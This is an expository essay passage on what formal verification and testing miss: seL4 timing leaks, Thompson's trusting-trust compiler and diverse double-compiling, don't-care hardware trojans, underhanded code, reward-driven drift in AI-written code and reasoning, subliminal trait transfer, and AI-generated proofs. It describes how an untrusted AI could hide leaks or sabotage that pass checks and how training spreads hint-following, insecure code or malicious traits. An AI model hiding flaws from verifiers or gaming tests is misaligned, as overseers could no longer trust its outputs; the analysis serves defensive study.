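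The extra work took 51 person-months. The team spent 23 of them removing free choices from the specification. These choices stood for decisions that user programs could observe and that the kernel based on details of its memory left out of the specification. An insecure implementation could have used a secret to make them. The team also had to replace the scheduler because, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*, the original had leaked information through its decisions about what to run next.

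Another leak arose because seL4 deletes an object only when the last reference to it disappears. A partition that gave up its reference could therefore detect whether another partition still had one. The team fixed this by requiring the system to keep a spare copy of every shared reference where no program can reach it.

The proof does not cover timing. A partition can overrun its time slot by making a request to the kernel just before the slot ends, and the next partition can detect the delay. Partitions may also share a cache, a small fast memory, and how quickly one partition's data loads can reveal information about another. Murray and colleagues think developers can reduce these timing channels on ordinary modern hardware but not eliminate them.

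The theorem also holds only if the system is set up so that devices cannot access memory directly and the timer is the only source of interrupts. The proof assumes that the hardware, the startup code and 450 lines of assembly code are correct. If someone moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them between partitions, the theorem might still hold for the model while the real machine leaked. The original proof also relied on the C compiler being correct. Murray and Sewell (2013), in *Above and Beyond*, report that this assumption is no longer necessary, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that the compiled kernel correctly implements the C code.

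The seL4 theorem does not depend on the honesty of the kernel's developers. If an untrusted AI delivered a kernel with the same proof, it could not have hidden a leak between partitions through the memory or registers that the model includes, but it could still have written code whose running time depends on a secret.

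## What do compilers, chips and underhanded code show about hidden behaviour?

The seL4 team began with proofs about C source code. A compiler translates that source into the executable that the computer runs, a file of machine instructions that people rarely read. If the compiler adds behaviour that is not in the source, the executable can be harmful even when the proof about the source is valid.

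### Clean source, compromised program

Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described a compiler with hidden behaviour in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) recounts that Thompson made two changes to the Unix C compiler. The first gave him a secret way into the login program when the compiler translated it. The second inserted both changes into the new compiler when the compiler translated its own source code.

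Thompson could then delete both changes from the source. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the altered compiler got another altered compiler, and reading the source would not reveal it. He tried this on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed. He had also altered the disassembler, which displays machine instructions in readable form, to hide the extra code. The compiler never left Bell Labs. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the same kind of attack ten years earlier, in a security review of the Multics operating system.

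Source code leaves a compiler some choice, because many executables implement it correctly and may differ in size, speed or memory use. Thompson's login program was not a correct implementation, because it let in someone whom the source code would have kept out. A verifier that compared the executable with the source would have been right to reject it, but people checked only the source before running the executable.

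The obvious remedies fail. Recompiling the source with the same compiler reproduces the hidden code. Compiler developers often run a self-test in which the compiler compiles its own source repeatedly until the result stops changing, but an altered compiler can pass, because it inserts the same hidden code each time. A different compiler would leave out the hidden code, but the executable it produced would differ from the original even if the original was clean, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether two executables behave alike.

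### Compiling the compiler twice

In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested a way round this problem, but apparently nobody tried it for years. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) quotes a 2004 message from the mailing list of GCC, a widely used compiler: "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it." Wheeler named the method diverse double-compiling and proved that it works under stated assumptions.

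The method requires a second compiler that the user trusts. It also requires the source code of the suspect compiler and of its parent, the compiler that supposedly produced it. (The parent is often an earlier version, and may even have the same source code.) There are three steps:

1. Compile the parent's source code with the trusted compiler, which gives a new copy of the parent.
2. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the new parent.
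3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The trusted compiler generates different machine instructions, so the new parent will not look like the original, but both come from the same source and should behave alike. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two compilers will translate it differently, but both translations will print 4. The parent's output is an executable, so the old and new parents should likewise produce identical files from the suspect compiler's source. If the suspect compiler contains code that did not come from its source, the files will differ. The suspect compiler never runs during these steps, so it cannot interfere.

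In effect, the method replaces a large set of correct executables with a single one that anybody can recompute.

The test depends on three main assumptions. The trusted compiler must interpret the parent's source as intended, including any non-standard language features. The parent must be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. The trusted compiler, and the computer and tools that run the test, must be free of hidden code that would affect this result. The trusted compiler can be slow, lack most features, and even be malicious in ways that do not affect the test. If the files match and the assumptions hold, the suspect executable corresponds to its source. If the files differ, either the suspect compiler did not come from its stated source or one of the assumptions is false.

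Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. With tcc, a small C compiler, he used GCC as the trusted compiler, and at first the files did not match. The mismatch had two causes, neither malicious. A bug made tcc generate slightly longer code than necessary when it compiled itself. In addition, tcc stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12-byte slots and never set the other two bytes, which held whatever was already in memory. After Wheeler patched both faults, the files matched.

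Wheeler also tested two small compilers for the language Lisp, one correct and one that its author had deliberately corrupted. Both could pass the usual self-test. Wheeler's result matched the correct compiler but not the corrupted one, and the mismatch revealed extra code for a login program.

The fourth was GCC itself, with Intel's compiler as the trusted one. Wheeler had to build his own GCC executable because Fedora Linux's makers had not kept enough information to reproduce the one they shipped. The files differed at first because GCC's build procedure, contrary to its documentation, did not fully rebuild one of its libraries. Once he corrected this, they matched exactly. So the method works on a large compiler, but the only sabotage it detected in these tests was in a very small one.

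To avoid detection, a saboteur would have to plant changes with the same effect in every compiler that a defender might use. The defender can keep the choice secret or even write a new compiler. The saboteur could also attack another part of the system, such as the operating system. Wheeler proposes treating that part as belonging to the compiler and rebuilding it too, along with all the software on the machine if necessary.

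*Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary build utility, once altered, can spread hidden code through a whole operating system. Building with a second compiler will not expose the code if both builds use the altered utility. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) shows that when AI agents rewrite their own code, contaminated test tasks can cause later versions to write insecure programs, although the attack's success depends on the agent and its model.

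### Chips that meet their specification

The source code did not determine the value of the two stray bytes in tcc's output. Any value was correct, so a hostile compiler could have chosen one that stored information.

Chip designers deliberately leave some values open. They describe a chip in a specialised programming language, and software translates the description into a circuit. If a value doesn't affect how the chip needs to work in some situation, the designer can mark it "don't care". The software then chooses 0 or 1, whichever gives a better circuit.

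In *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*, Fern (2016) showed that a saboteur can exploit this freedom. Most of the hardware trojans (malicious circuits in a chip) that researchers had studied break the chip's specification, but only under rare conditions that tests are unlikely to reach, such as after thousands of clock cycles. Fern's trojans never break the specification, so they do not need a rare condition to escape detection.

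Fern's simplest example is a circuit that takes in four bits of data and, depending on a control setting, passes them on unchanged, combines them with a secret key, or inverts them. For a fourth setting, the designer has marked the output "don't care", and a sabotaged version outputs the key in that setting. Fern compared the sabotaged circuit with the original design using a commercial equivalence checker, a tool that proves whether a circuit matches its design, and it found nothing wrong. Testing every possible input would not expose the sabotage either, because the design allows every result.

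The data and the key in this block have four bits each, which makes 256 combinations. In the fourth setting, each combination may produce any of 16 outputs, so there are 16^256, or 2^1024, permitted versions of the block. Only 2^64 of them ignore the key. An honest tool chooses among the permitted versions to save space on the chip, but the equivalence checker accepts any of them.

Chips are therefore the purest of the three cases. Even a perfect check of Fern's circuit against its design finds no fault, whereas a better check would have found the one in Thompson's compiler. A program that leaks secrets through the refinement paradox also passes such a check. Fern's list of possible saboteurs includes the software that translates the design, and an untrusted AI would have the same role if it produced the circuit.

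An independent rebuild of the circuit does not solve this problem, because two uncompromised tools may fill in the don't-care values differently, so a mismatch would not be evidence of sabotage. Comparing finished chips is harder still. Wheeler thinks diverse double-compiling could work for hardware in principle, but deciding whether two chips are the same would require something like an electron microscope. Small manufacturing defects would cause false alarms, and contracts often forbid designers from seeing the final layout of their own chips.

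### Which open values are dangerous?

A designer could remove the choice by giving every don't-care value a fixed setting, but that makes the circuit larger. Fixing only the dangerous values adds less circuitry. A don't-care value is dangerous if the chip can reach a situation where the value is used and something an attacker can observe depends on it.

To test one don't-care bit, Fern makes two copies of the circuit, with the bit set to 0 in one and 1 in the other. A solver then looks for an input that makes their outputs differ. If there is none, the bit is safe. If there is one, it matters only if it can occur in practice, since it may require a state the circuit never enters. The method resembles the two-copy test for noninterference, with the don't-care bit in place of the secret.

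One of Fern's examples has six don't-care bits. Four are harmless because they apply only when a counter reads 5, 6 or 7, and the counter repeatedly counts from 0 to 4. Another part of the circuit always blocks the fifth bit before it reaches an output. Only the sixth can affect an output, so it needs a fixed value.

Fern then applied the test to a publicly available elliptic-curve processor with more than 300,000 logic gates. The processor multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number, which is the basic step in elliptic-curve cryptography. Engineers don't normally mind what its outputs are partway through a calculation, as long as the final answer is right. Fern read the design and found don't-care bits that left one output undefined at an intermediate step. A saboteur could use that output to leak the entire secret number at that step without changing the final answer.

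The processor has 538 don't-care bits. The automated analysis, which took a few minutes per bit, classified 35 of them as definitely dangerous, including the two behind the trojan that Fern had found by hand. It cleared 231. The other 272 could affect an output, but perhaps only in states that the processor never enters. A commercial tool showed that 39 of these were in unreachable parts of the design. The circuit was too large to work out every reachable state, so the remaining 233 stayed in doubt.

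Fern measured how much larger the circuit became when the don't-care bits were set to 0. The 233 doubtful bits are all in a separate arithmetic block, which has its own column in the table.

| Bits set to 0 | Extra area in the control unit | Extra area in the arithmetic block |
|---|---|---|
| The 35 definitely dangerous bits | 0.04% | None |
| Those and the 272 possibly dangerous bits | 1.80% | 3.87% |
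| All 538 bits | 8.00% | 3.87% |

Fixing only the bits known to be dangerous adds almost no overhead. A cautious designer who also fixes the doubtful bits adds more, but in the control unit this is still less than a quarter of the overhead of fixing everything. These figures come from a single processor, so the savings could be quite different for other designs.

### Freedom that nobody marked

Fern's test for don't-care bits covers only values that a designer has explicitly marked, but much of a chip's behaviour is undefined because nobody described it. For example, a queue outputs stored data on request, but its specification may not define what its output wires carry during the frequent moments when there is no request. Fern used idle moments on a chip's bus, the shared wires that connect its parts, to build a hidden channel. On a computer running Linux, this channel let an ordinary user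 see data that the administrator was reading from and writing to memory.

In *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems*, Fern, San and Cheng (2017) write that it is often impossible to specify a design completely. They look instead for trojans that are already there. An engineer lists each signal x together with a condition C under which its value should not matter. If f is an output of the design, a solver then checks whether both parts of this statement can be true at once:

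C holds, and f with x = x₀ differs from f with x = x₁.

Here x₀ and x₁ are two possible values of the signal. If the solver finds a case, a signal that should be irrelevant is affecting the output, and the engineer investigates. On two small designs, the method flagged signals that the trojans used and raised no false alarms on the clean versions. It took less than ten seconds for each. But it can find a trojan only if the list includes the right signal and condition. Fern and colleagues describe the work of compiling such lists as "far from complete".

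One way to find missing entries is to make small changes to a design and rerun its tests. If a change alters something an attacker can see but every test still passes, the tests do not cover that behaviour. Fern tried this on a controller for serial communication and found a class of possible trojans in undefined parts of the bus protocol.

Fern and Cheng's *Evaluating Assertion Set Completeness to Expose Hardware Trojans and Verification Blindspots* starts from the rules that engineers already write for testing a chip. Fern and Cheng run the design and record when no rule applies to a signal. Each gap may be a missing rule, a hiding place for a trojan, or behaviour that can safely be left unspecified, and engineers do not want to waste time on the harmless ones. They found four gaps for the output of a simple queue, and a solver showed that three were safe. The fourth occurred when reading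 from an empty queue was attempted, much like the empty list that Jaeger and Hardin's malicious developer exploited.

### Code written to deceive a reader

Rebuilding a program does not help if the harm is already in the source code. In the Underhanded C Contest, which began in 2005, entrants write C programs that look innocent to a careful reader but do something harmful. The verifier is a person, and the specification is informal, roughly that the program should do its stated job and nothing suspicious. Wheeler calls such programs "maliciously misleading code" and cites the contest and an attack on the Linux kernel as evidence that people can write them. Diverse double-compiling would correctly report that the executable matches the source, even though both contain the harm.

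It is debatable whether this is leftover choice. If readers are supposed to judge whether a program is harmless, then accepting a harmful one is a mistake, and the verifier is not sound. In practice, though, readers can only judge whether a program looks harmless, so an author who knows how people read code can pick a harmful program from the many that look harmless.

Automatic scanners have a similar weakness. They mostly search for common accidental mistakes, and a saboteur can run the same scanners and revise the program until the scanners find nothing. This is adversarial selection, with the scanner as the verifier. If the planted flaw looks like a common mistake, the saboteur can also claim it was an accident.

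Wheeler points out that simple precautions would defeat many of the known tricks. Some rely on misleading layout, which disappears if reviewers automatically reformat the code before reading it. Others rely on errors that are easy to make in C but prevented by other languages. Reviewers can also learn to spot confusing constructions, or use tools that forbid them. Wheeler also suggests developing scanners and never releasing them, so that a saboteur cannot practise against them.

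Reading source code catches many problems. A team regularly searches the source code of the OpenBSD operating system for security holes, and Wheeler credits this practice with the system's excellent security record. The contest shows that deceptive programs are possible, but it doesn't measure how often experienced reviewers would miss one in ordinary work.

A formal specification can replace the reader's judgement for any harm that its author can state exactly. For example, a check for noninterference will reject a program that copies a password into its public output, however innocent the code looks. If nobody thought to specify a harm, someone still has to read the code, and no known procedure guarantees that the reader will notice it.

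## Do unchecked properties get worse when nobody intends harm?

Harm can arise by accident because of how developers train AI systems to write code and proofs. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that scored well. If high-scoring programs tend to have some property that the tests ignore, training makes that property more common. This is drift, a change in unchecked properties caused by pressure to pass the check rather than by hostile intent. Drift can also happen without training, when a developer generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

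Pressure to pass a test changes an unchecked property only if outputs with the property score differently, on average, from outputs without it. Training makes the property more common if it helps outputs pass, and less common if it takes extra effort or lowers reward. A property with no link to the score stays near its usual level, so the pressure does not make every unchecked property worse.

### A safety check that costs a millisecond

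Suppose a company trains a model to write programs that look up entries in a table. Every program passes the tests, and faster programs score higher. Most of the programs first check that the requested entry exists, which stops them from reading memory they shouldn't. The tests never ask for a missing entry, so the check doesn't affect whether a program passes, but it does slow the program down. A program takes 5 milliseconds to run with the check and 4 without it.

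Suppose also that each round of training multiplies every program's share of the output by its speed, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. At the start, 90% of the programs have the safety check, so programs with it outnumber those without it 9 to 1. Each round multiplies that ratio by 200/250, or 0.8. The table shows the results for this property and two others, each considered on its own.

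| Unchecked property | Effect on running time | Share at the start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that the entry exists | 5 ms instead of 4 | 90% | 49% | 9% |
| Uses British spelling in its comments | None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Keeps users' past requests in memory | 4 ms instead of 5 | 10% | 51% | 91% |

Safety and privacy both got worse because they were linked to speed, though nobody wanted less of either. A search can also exploit something its designers never considered, like the evolved circuit that relied on unintended physical effects.

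In this example, the safety check becomes less common only because the tests score speed. If they recorded only pass or fail, every program would earn the same reward, and 90% would still have the check after any number of rounds. Adding a time limit would make the check less common again. If programs with the check exceeded the limit one time in 20, the ratio of programs with the check to programs without it would fall by 5% a round, and after 50 rounds only 41% of programs would have the check.

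Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such changes follow an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let s be 1 for a program that has the property and 0 for one that doesn't. Let w be the program's share after a round of training divided by its share before. The old level of the property is the average of s, and the new level is the average of w × s. Since w averages 1, the change in level is

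average of (w × s) − (average of w) × (average of s),

which is the covariance of w and s. In the first round of the example, the average speed is 205 runs a second, so w is 200/205, or 0.976, for programs with the safety check. The change is 0.9 × 0.976 − 0.9, or about −0.022, which takes the share from 90% to 87.8%.

The equation holds for any training that only changes how often each output appears, but Soubki and colleagues note that it does not predict where a training run will end up. It refers to what training actually reinforces, which may differ from what the developers meant to reward.

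### Following hints that nobody rewarded

To see drift in a real model, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, ran each version three times, and then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints.

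The questions had four options, so a hint that was right 25% of the time was no better than a guess. Models trained with hints that were right 25% of the time or less, or with no hints, were almost unaffected by wrong hints. When the training hints were right 50% of the time, one of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. At 75% and 90%, two of three runs did. The model did not need this shortcut, since it learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly when trained without hints. The third run at 90% did not produce such a model, which suggests that a link to reward makes drift possible but not certain.

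A sound verifier would still reject the wrong answers, so this experiment demonstrates the mechanism rather than a failure of verified output. A second experiment measured something closer to an unchecked property. The researchers tracked 15 features of another model's internal activity while the model trained on arithmetic word problems. Five were more active when the model got the answer right, five were less active, and five had almost no connection with success. Over 20 training steps, the first five generally rose, the next five generally fell, and the last five moved a little at times but stayed near their starting levels overall.

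### Code that works but is not secure

Security is a natural place to look for drift, because tests of whether a program works often don't cover security. Insecure code alone isn't evidence of drift, because drift requires a change. A model that learns from programmers' code will reproduce their security mistakes even if training never rewards insecurity.

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) gives a rough baseline for vulnerabilities in AI-written code. Blain and Noiseux asked seven models to write 500 programs each for security-sensitive tasks and found at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. For 1,055 findings, a solver produced a specific input that would trigger the fault. The programs had not first passed a functional test or proof, so the figures don't measure how often verified code is vulnerable. The prompts also concentrated on risky operations, and Blain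 and Noiseux used their own company's tool. For integer overflows, the solver could choose input values that the surrounding software might never allow. Still, six of the seven findings they tried to exploit were real. They suspect that the models learned the most common error, a missing check on how much memory to reserve, from C code on the internet.

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested the same programs for both function and security. They studied 32 models from seven companies, including three successive generations from each company. Every model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, for a total of 380,800 programs in five languages. One set of tests checked whether each program worked, and another ran it with an input designed to exploit a particular weakness. The prompts did not mention security.

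Among the newest generation of flagship models, the share of all programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other evaluations also found many insecure programs among those that worked. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, reports that about a third of one model's programs were working and secure, a third worked but were insecure, and a third did not work. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), AI systems wrote web applications, and 51 of the 73 that worked also withstood the researchers' attacks.

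In every model family that Santos de Moura and colleagues studied, the newest flagship produced more programs that both worked and were secure. If pressure to pass functional tests steadily made code less secure, newer models should have done worse. For Google's models, the share of all programs that worked but were insecure barely changed, from 31% for the oldest flagship to 28% for the newest. But the share that worked rose from 69% to 94%, so the insecure share of working programs fell from about 44% to 30%.

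Some weaknesses did get worse. In text-search tasks, code from earlier Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek flagship models treated the user's search term as plain text. Code from the newest ones treats it as a pattern with special symbols, so an attacker can submit one that takes an enormous amount of computation to match. Code from OpenAI's newest models also sometimes reads past the end of a block of memory, which code from its oldest models never did in these tests. Drift might explain these reversals, but companies change their data, methods and model sizes between generations, so comparing released models cannot isolate the effect of rewarding code that works.

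Comparing programming languages gives better evidence about the link itself. In one group of tasks, which involve checking a digital signature, 73% of working Go programs and 71% of working C programs are insecure, typically because they accept signatures made with an algorithm they should reject. The figure for Python is 4%. The Python library will not read signed data unless the program specifies the permitted algorithm, so a program that omits this precaution fails functional tests. Go and C programs can omit it and still pass.

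Making programs more secure can also stop them from working. According to *SoK*, the prompting method that made the largest share of working programs secure often broke programs that had worked before. But in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, a prompt with curated security guidance raised the number of secure applications to 58 of the 67 that worked, and nearly as many worked as before. In a smaller trial by Blain and Noiseux, a general instruction to write secure code had much less effect, reducing the vulnerable share from 64.8% to 60.8%.

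### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

The maintainers of an open-source project decide what code goes into it, and they can judge many properties of that code at once. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reports a trial in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes. The maintainers did not know whether an AI or a person had written each patch. Of the patches, 265 had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in Python projects.

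The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore counted 68% approval as a full score. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some rejections were about style, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the patch broke something else or didn't fix the original problem, and the tests were too weak to establish that it worked. If about half of the accepted outputs are unsatisfactory, a random pick would often disappoint the user too, which means much of the fault lies with the specification.

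The trial provides little evidence that training on tests has made code quality decline. Test scores rose faster than maintainers' approval, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but METR calls this weak evidence. The difference shrank to a statistically insignificant 4.1 points when METR included only models that had been the best of their time. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. The models had only one attempt at each patch, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

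Attempts to improve the quality of AI-written code have had mixed effects on correctness. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) found that adding a reward for code quality maintained or improved correctness. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of this research, describes a system that learned to imitate each user's Java style. Its style score rose from 46 to 66, while the share of correct programs fell from 30% to 26%. The review also describes a model that wrote empty code or only comments when researchers rewarded it for quality alone. Because these results come from training models for quality or style, they don't show whether rewarding a model only for passing tests would make quality worse.

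### Reasoning that stops being readable

When only a model's answer counts towards the reward, the reasoning it writes before the answer is an unchecked property. Researchers can observe drift more directly in this reasoning, because they can compare the same model before and after training.

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through rewards for correct answers and for following a simple format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. DeepSeek trained a successor on examples of readable reasoning and rewarded it for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's finding that the language reward caused "a slight degradation" in performance, which suggests that mixing languages had helped a little.

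*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer puts no pressure on the wording of the reasoning. This explains why the wording can change, but not why it would move in a particular direction. In *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), reasoning in other languages reverted to whichever language had dominated the model's original training, probably because the model solved more problems in that language. However, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which a reward for accuracy alone eliminated language consistency, and an additional reward restored it with no loss of accuracy. So training can remove a property even when keeping it would not reduce accuracy.

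Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured its reasoning in two ways. First, they cut the reasoning off at different points and made the model answer immediately. If the model already gave its final answer when cut off near the beginning, the rest of the reasoning had little influence on that answer. Second, they gave the reasoning to another model and checked whether that model reached the same answer with and without the question.

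Reasoning became less important on 19 of the 40 tasks by the first measure and less sufficient on 17 by the second, so the decline was not general. Both measures reliably improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures ended up very low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so good reasoning had brought no extra reward there. When Yu and colleagues added a reward for either measure, the reasoning improved and accuracy stayed about the same.

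Weaker evidence comes from comparing different models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models partial reasoning from 12 stronger ones, using 84,396 pieces of reasoning. More accurate models tended to produce reasoning that helped the weaker models less, but the correlation was only −0.39, and Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the most accurate, produced the most helpful reasoning. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that training for accuracy made reasoning less useful.

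Answer length can also drift. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), researchers trained models to answer law and finance questions, using scores from AI graders. Whichever grader they used, the average answer grew from around 2,000 tokens (word fragments) to about 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000. By the end, 35% to 96% of answers were cut off at the limit. The researchers did not isolate the cause of the growth.

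### Can sampling and new tests find the problem?

Drift should be easier to deal with than adversarial selection, because it produces flaws at about the same rate whether or not anyone is checking. If a flaw affects one in 100 outputs, an auditor who examines 300 random outputs has a 95% chance of seeing it. A hostile generator could return clean outputs during the audit and a flawed one afterwards.

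Sampling works less well for rare flaws. For a flaw that affects one output in a million, the auditor would need about three million samples to have the same chance of finding it. That may be practical if a computer can run the test, but not if a person has to read each program.

The auditor also needs a test that detects the flaw. Blain and Noiseux asked models to review 89 of the models' own programs that the solver had shown to be vulnerable, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. Six widely used security tools together found only 2 of 90 such flaws. Comparing the work of different models can also miss a flaw they share. In tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues, almost every model's code wrote unfiltered user input into log files, which lets an attacker forge log entries.

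Better tests find faults that earlier ones missed, but they still reject some correct patches and accept some wrong ones. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined 60 AI-written patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests but failed a stricter set, and found that eight were correct. Seven of these had failed because a new test required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and the eighth because the test was broken. Of 30 patches that passed both sets, three were wrong for inputs that no test covered.

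Samples also have to resemble the conditions of later use. In the arithmetic experiment, a model that followed every hint would have scored about 90% on questions whose hints were right 90% of the time. An auditor who sampled only those questions might conclude that the model had learned arithmetic.

Finally, the auditor should keep some tests out of training. Once developers reward a model for passing a new test, that test becomes part of the check, and training puts pressure on whatever the check still misses. Yu and colleagues guarded against this when they rewarded reasoning that was sufficient without the question. A model could have earned that reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so they checked the result with a stricter measure that removed any restatement of the question, and the improvement remained.

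### Traits hidden in ordinary data

Checking a sample of outputs cannot reveal a property that nobody can recognise in them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that was not a list of numbers in the required format. They then trained a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

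The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The researchers generated numbers with a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code, and also filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, while models trained on numbers from a normal model almost never did. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning.

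The filter acted as a verifier, and the trait passed through the choice among acceptable lists. It resembled a covert message, except that nobody had composed it or agreed on a code. The two models did need a common starting point. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when the models' further training began from different base models. They also proved a limited theorem that helps to explain this. If the first model is one small training step away from the shared starting point, a small step towards imitating it on any data will usually move the second model closer to the first, and will never move it further away.

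Subliminal learning is a danger only to people who use a model's output to train another model. Someone who only reads the numbers is unaffected. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Developers can reduce the risk of subliminal learning if the model they train has a different base model from the one that generated the data. They can also test the trained model instead of its training data, but they still have to guess which traits to test for.

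## Does it matter if nobody understands a verified proof or program?

If the checker is sound and the formal statement means what its author intended, a verified theorem is true whether or not anyone can follow the proof. Similarly, a program with a valid proof meets its specification even if nobody ever reads the code.

A person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls an assignment from his first term as a graduate student. He spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript until he felt he had checked all of it. When he began to present the proof, his adviser asked for the intuition instead of the details, and Fortnow writes that he "had nothing" to offer.

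Someone who understands why a verified proof works can explain it and use its method on other problems. They may also notice that the theorem is slightly different from the intended one, perhaps because the proof is suspiciously easy, or notice something about the result that the checker ignores.

### Proofs too long to read

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and had a computer work through them. Some mathematicians distrusted a computation that nobody could repeat by hand. Others complained that it did not explain why four colours are enough. Georges Gonthier addressed the distrust in 2005 with a proof checked in Coq, but his proof still works through hundreds of cases, so it does little to provide the missing explanation.

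In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². They showed that you can colour each number from 1 to 7,824 red or blue without giving all three members of any triple the same colour, but that you can't do this for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof of impossibility took up 200 terabytes, about 3,000 times as much as the exported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The only reason for the limit to be found in it is that every colouring of the numbers up to 7,825 fails.

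A very long formal proof can still be understandable, because much of it is routine. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, gives the example of a theorem about randomised algorithms whose proof comes down to one formula and an argument about probability. In Lean, the author must also prove that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can evaluate the formula reasonably fast. This is obvious because the formula only combines strings of bits in elementary ways, and an informal account on the blog in 2025 didn't mention it for that reason, but it is "just very complicated to formalize in Lean". The 17 million lines behind the Riemann Hypothesis may therefore contain a much shorter argument that people could learn.

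### Two days with the refutation of ETH

People have already extracted a shorter argument from one of the AI proofs of 2026. OpenAI announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. By 28 October, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Anthropic had released its own proof, and the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler one.

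They could simplify the proof because OpenAI had proved more than it needed to. The hypothesis holds that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above 0. To refute it, an author only needs an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is, up to a constant factor,

n × log log n / √(log n).

O'Donnell and Kintali settled for weaker bounds that are easier to prove.

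Readers also worked out what the result does and does not imply. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that it gives a faster general way to simulate machines that are allowed to guess. Fortnow explained that it does not speed up solving the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

OpenAI's paper does not mention that the algorithm is no practical improvement on exhaustive search, which Szeider calculated a day later. Checking the proof would not reveal this, because the Lean theorem only concerns how the running time grows. The formula does suggest it, since even if the constant factor were 1, the exponent would not fall to half of n until n reached 2^256, or about 10^77 (taking logarithms to base 2). In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the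 method practical solvers use.

O'Donnell's and Kintali's proofs make OpenAI's proof unnecessary, though they don't show whether it contains something odd. Anyone who relies on O'Donnell's version no longer depends on which of the many valid proofs the model returned, although the model still supplied the central idea.

Few AI proofs will get this much attention. Experts had worked with the hypothesis since 1999, and OpenAI arranged for three of them, including the two who proposed it, to study the refutation. By contrast, *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release of 722 papers covered 372 major problems in one night. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, the mathematician Frank Calegari (2026) writes that these papers contain tremendous ideas but are "atrociously written", and that some are wrong. Only some of the papers have Lean proofs. For the others,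 a person who understands the argument is still the main safeguard against error.

### Is understanding the goal of mathematics?

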